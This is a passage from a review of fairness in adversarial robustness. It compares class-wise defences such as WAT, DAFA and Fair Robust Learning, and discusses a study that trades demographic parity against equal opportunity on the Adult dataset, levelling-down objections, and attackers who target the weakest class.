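| Fair Robust Learning | 46.54% | 28.1% | 48.6% | 46.09% | 26.4% | 48.3% |
| Balance training | 48.18% | 20.7% | 51.2% | 44.90% | 21.9% | 47.5% |
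| CFA | 50.37% | 26.7% | 53.0% | – | – | – |
| WAT | 45.97% | 29.5% | 47.8% | 46.80% | 30.9% | 48.6% |
| DAFA | 48.05% | 29.0% | 50.2% | – | – | – |
| Class optimal distribution | – | – | – | 46.57% | 32.3% | 48.2% |
| Teacher, no class temperatures | 51.25% | 25.5% | 54.1% | – | – | – |
| Teacher, class temperatures | 50.25% | 31.0% | 52.4% | – | – | – |
| The same, with class weights and budgets | 49.17% | 35.0% | 50.7% | – | – | – |

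Most of the methods protect the worst class better than standard adversarial training, and the gains hold up under a strong attack. But the other classes did worse in nearly every case. They lost 1.1 to 1.9 points under Fair Robust Learning and 2.0 under class optimal distribution training, compared with standard adversarial training. They lost 2.8 to 3.7 points under WAT and 0.5 under DAFA, compared with TRADES. With class temperatures, they lost 1.7 points compared with using the same teacher without the temperatures, and adding class weights and budgets doubled the drop to 3.4 points.

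CFA is the exception because it slightly widened the gap between the weakest class and the others. Its worst class gained only 0.8 points over TRADES, while the other classes gained 2.4. Balance training did worse than TRADES on the worst class in both sets of runs.

The size of these gains depends on the baseline. TRADES, which has no fairness mechanism, beats standard adversarial training by 6 to 9 points on the worst class. DAFA's gain over TRADES is 3.1 points here but was 9.2 in its own trial, mainly because TRADES did 4.6 points worse on the worst class there. Zhao and colleagues chose the version of each network with the best mean of average and worst-class robustness. This can help the weakest class without any change in training and may partly explain the difference, but the two trials also used different attacks and training runs.

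Small differences between methods are also unreliable. The two papers' figures for the same method differ by 1 to 2 points on the worst class, as much as the gaps between several of the fairness methods. Lee and colleagues averaged DAFA's results over the last five passes of three training runs because accuracy on individual classes varies more than overall accuracy. The networks trained with a teacher had a further advantage because their teacher was a much larger network.

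Larger networks may be able to protect the weakest classes without lowering accuracy on the strong ones. On a Wide ResNet, class optimal distribution training raised the worst class's accuracy to 33.4%, from 22.3% with standard adversarial training, and the other nine classes gained about 1.7 points. TRADES still had a higher average accuracy on that network, at 52.19% compared with 50.16%.

### Constraining one fairness measure and reversing another

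Equalising robust accuracy across classes leaves open the question of what to equalise across groups of people. In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, Rivas and Frank (2026) added a fairness limit to adversarial training on Adult, a dataset of 45,222 personal records used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Each record lists the person as a man or a woman, but the classifier does not see this field. In the tests, an attacker could change six numeric fields, such as age and weekly working hours, by up to 0.3 standard deviations each.

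The limit concerns demographic parity, which means that a classifier gives positive predictions to the same share of men and women. During training, the average predicted probabilities for attacked records had to satisfy

$$(\bar p_{\text{men}}-\bar p_{\text{women}})^2\le\tau$$

so at τ = 0.015 they could differ by about 12 points. Rivas and Frank also measured equal opportunity, which compares only people who really do earn more than $50,000 and asks whether the men and women among them are equally likely to get a positive prediction.

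Adversarial training alone hardly changed the parity gap on unattacked records. For logistic regression, the gap was 18.95 points after ordinary training and 18.48 after adversarial training. Adding the limit at τ = 0.015 roughly halved it, to 9.13 points. But the gap in equal opportunity reversed, from 17.32 points in men's favour to 2.97 in women's. For a small neural network, the equal opportunity gap went from 8.74 points in men's favour to 8.70 in women's.

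The change of sign for logistic regression is uncertain at this limit, because there were only three training runs and the standard deviation was 4.37 points. It is much clearer at τ = 0.005, where the parity gap under attack was 0.25 points and the gap in equal opportunity was 19.87 points in women's favour. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on high earners and on everyone else, was 58.98%, compared with 71.88% for adversarial training without a limit.

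This conflict arises when a larger share of one group belongs to the positive class. Suppose 30 of 100 men and 10 of 100 women earn more than $50,000. A perfect classifier has no gap in equal opportunity but a parity gap of 20 points. To give 20 positive predictions to each group, it would have to reject 10 of the high-earning men and accept 10 women who earn $50,000 or less. Only two thirds of the high-earning men would then get a positive prediction, compared with all of the high-earning women.

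Parity improved mostly because men's rate of positive predictions fell. With logistic regression at τ = 0.015, the share of men given a positive prediction fell by 8.39 points, while the share of women rose by 0.95. Among high earners, men's chance of a positive prediction fell by 15.75 points and women's rose by 4.54.

The study tested robustness only with PGD, from a single random start, and did not include a classifier trained with the fairness limit but without attacks. It also compares decisions about men and women rather than how well each group withstands attacks, so it does not measure robustness bias. Measures of robustness can conflict in a similar way, though. Suppose a network classifies 90% of one group's photographs correctly without an attack and 70% of another's. If both groups have a robust accuracy of 54%, attacks succeed on 40% of the first group's correctly classified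 photographs but only 23% of the second group's, which is a robustness bias of 0.17.

### When a robustness gap is unfair

A gap between cats and automobiles is unfair to nobody, but a gap between groups of people may be, depending on what fairness requires.

Xu and colleagues argue for equal protection using a standard they call equalized robustness, which requires every class to have about the same robust error. They adapt it from research on fairness between groups of people, where the usual requirement is that predictions be equally good for each group. Applied to people, the argument is that everyone who has to rely on a system has the same claim to its protection.

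Another standard is to make the worst-off group as safe as possible, as WAT's objective does for classes. This standard allows a gap between groups if closing it would not help the weakest one. The argument for maximising average robustness is that every successful attack counts, whoever the victim is. If the harms are equally serious and attackers choose their targets at random, the defence with the highest average robustness leaves the fewest victims.

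Suppose a face recognition system withstands attacks on 70% of one group's photographs and 40% of another's, and the groups are the same size. Retraining could change these figures to 50% and 45%, or to 40% and 40%. The original system has the highest average, and the first retrained system protects the weaker group best. Someone who cared only about equality would choose the second retrained system, which makes one group much less safe and doesn't help the other.

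Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell develop the levelling-down objection in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2024), which criticises fairness methods that close gaps by making the better-off group worse off. They propose minimum standards for every group, so that a system becomes fairer by helping those below the minimum. Rivas and Frank cite the article when they warn that a smaller disparity does not by itself show that people are better off.

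The objection is strongest when the weaker group gains nothing, but in most of the class trials the weakest class did gain. WAT and class optimal distribution training strengthened the worst class while weakening some others. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the other classes lose relative to the worst class's gain, and they can lose much more. On STL-10, class optimal distribution training raised worst-class robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 5.75% to 13.25% but lowered the average from 33.88% to 29.54%. If the same class stayed worst, the other classes lost about seven correct predictions for each one that it gained.

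The paper nevertheless gives this result the best score in its STL-10 comparison. The score, called the fairness elasticity coefficient, compares percentage changes, and worst-class accuracy rose by 130% from a very low starting point while average accuracy fell by 13%. Such a score depends on a judgement about how much the weakest class should count, so the separate accuracies are more informative.

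A gap in robustness is hardest to justify when closing it makes no group worse off. Fair Robust Learning improved both average and worst-class robustness to PGD on SVHN, and FairAT did the same on CIFAR-10. If such results hold for groups of people under strong attacks, a developer can't justify leaving the gap in place by arguing that closing it would lower average robustness or would only make the better-protected groups worse off. When protecting one group does make another less safe, developers need to know how much an error harms each group.

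### Attackers who choose the weakest class

Security is also a reason to protect the weakest class, regardless of one's view of fairness. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* points out that a skilled attacker can find the vulnerable classes and target them. Zhang, Guo and colleagues make the same point about rare classes, which an attacker can target as often as they like, however rarely those classes appear in the data. Against such an attacker, a defence is only as good as its worst-class robust accuracy, so extra protection for a stronger class such as automobiles does not help.

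The results table shows how common this kind of attack has to be before it changes the choice of defence. In the runs on the right, TRADES has an average 2.95 points higher than class optimal distribution training, but its worst class is 7.8 points lower. If a share q of attacks aims at the weakest class and the rest fall evenly on all classes, the two defences are equally good when

$$2.95\,(1-q)=7.8\,q$$

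which gives q = 0.27. Once more than about 27% of attacks aim at the weakest class, class optimal distribution training stops more of them. On STL-10, the same calculation gives 55%, because the improvement in the worst class is smaller and the loss in the average larger.

This argument justifies weakening strong classes only as far as doing so strengthens the weakest. Making every class as vulnerable as cats would not prevent any attacks on cats, and it would give attackers more targets. The argument also depends on the attacker being free to choose the class, and the person streaming a boxing match in Gilmer and colleagues' example does not have that choice.

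Class-level remedies offer little protection against an attacker who can choose which image to attack. With class-specific temperatures, weights and budgets combined, the network still misclassifies 65% of the images in its worst class under AutoAttack.
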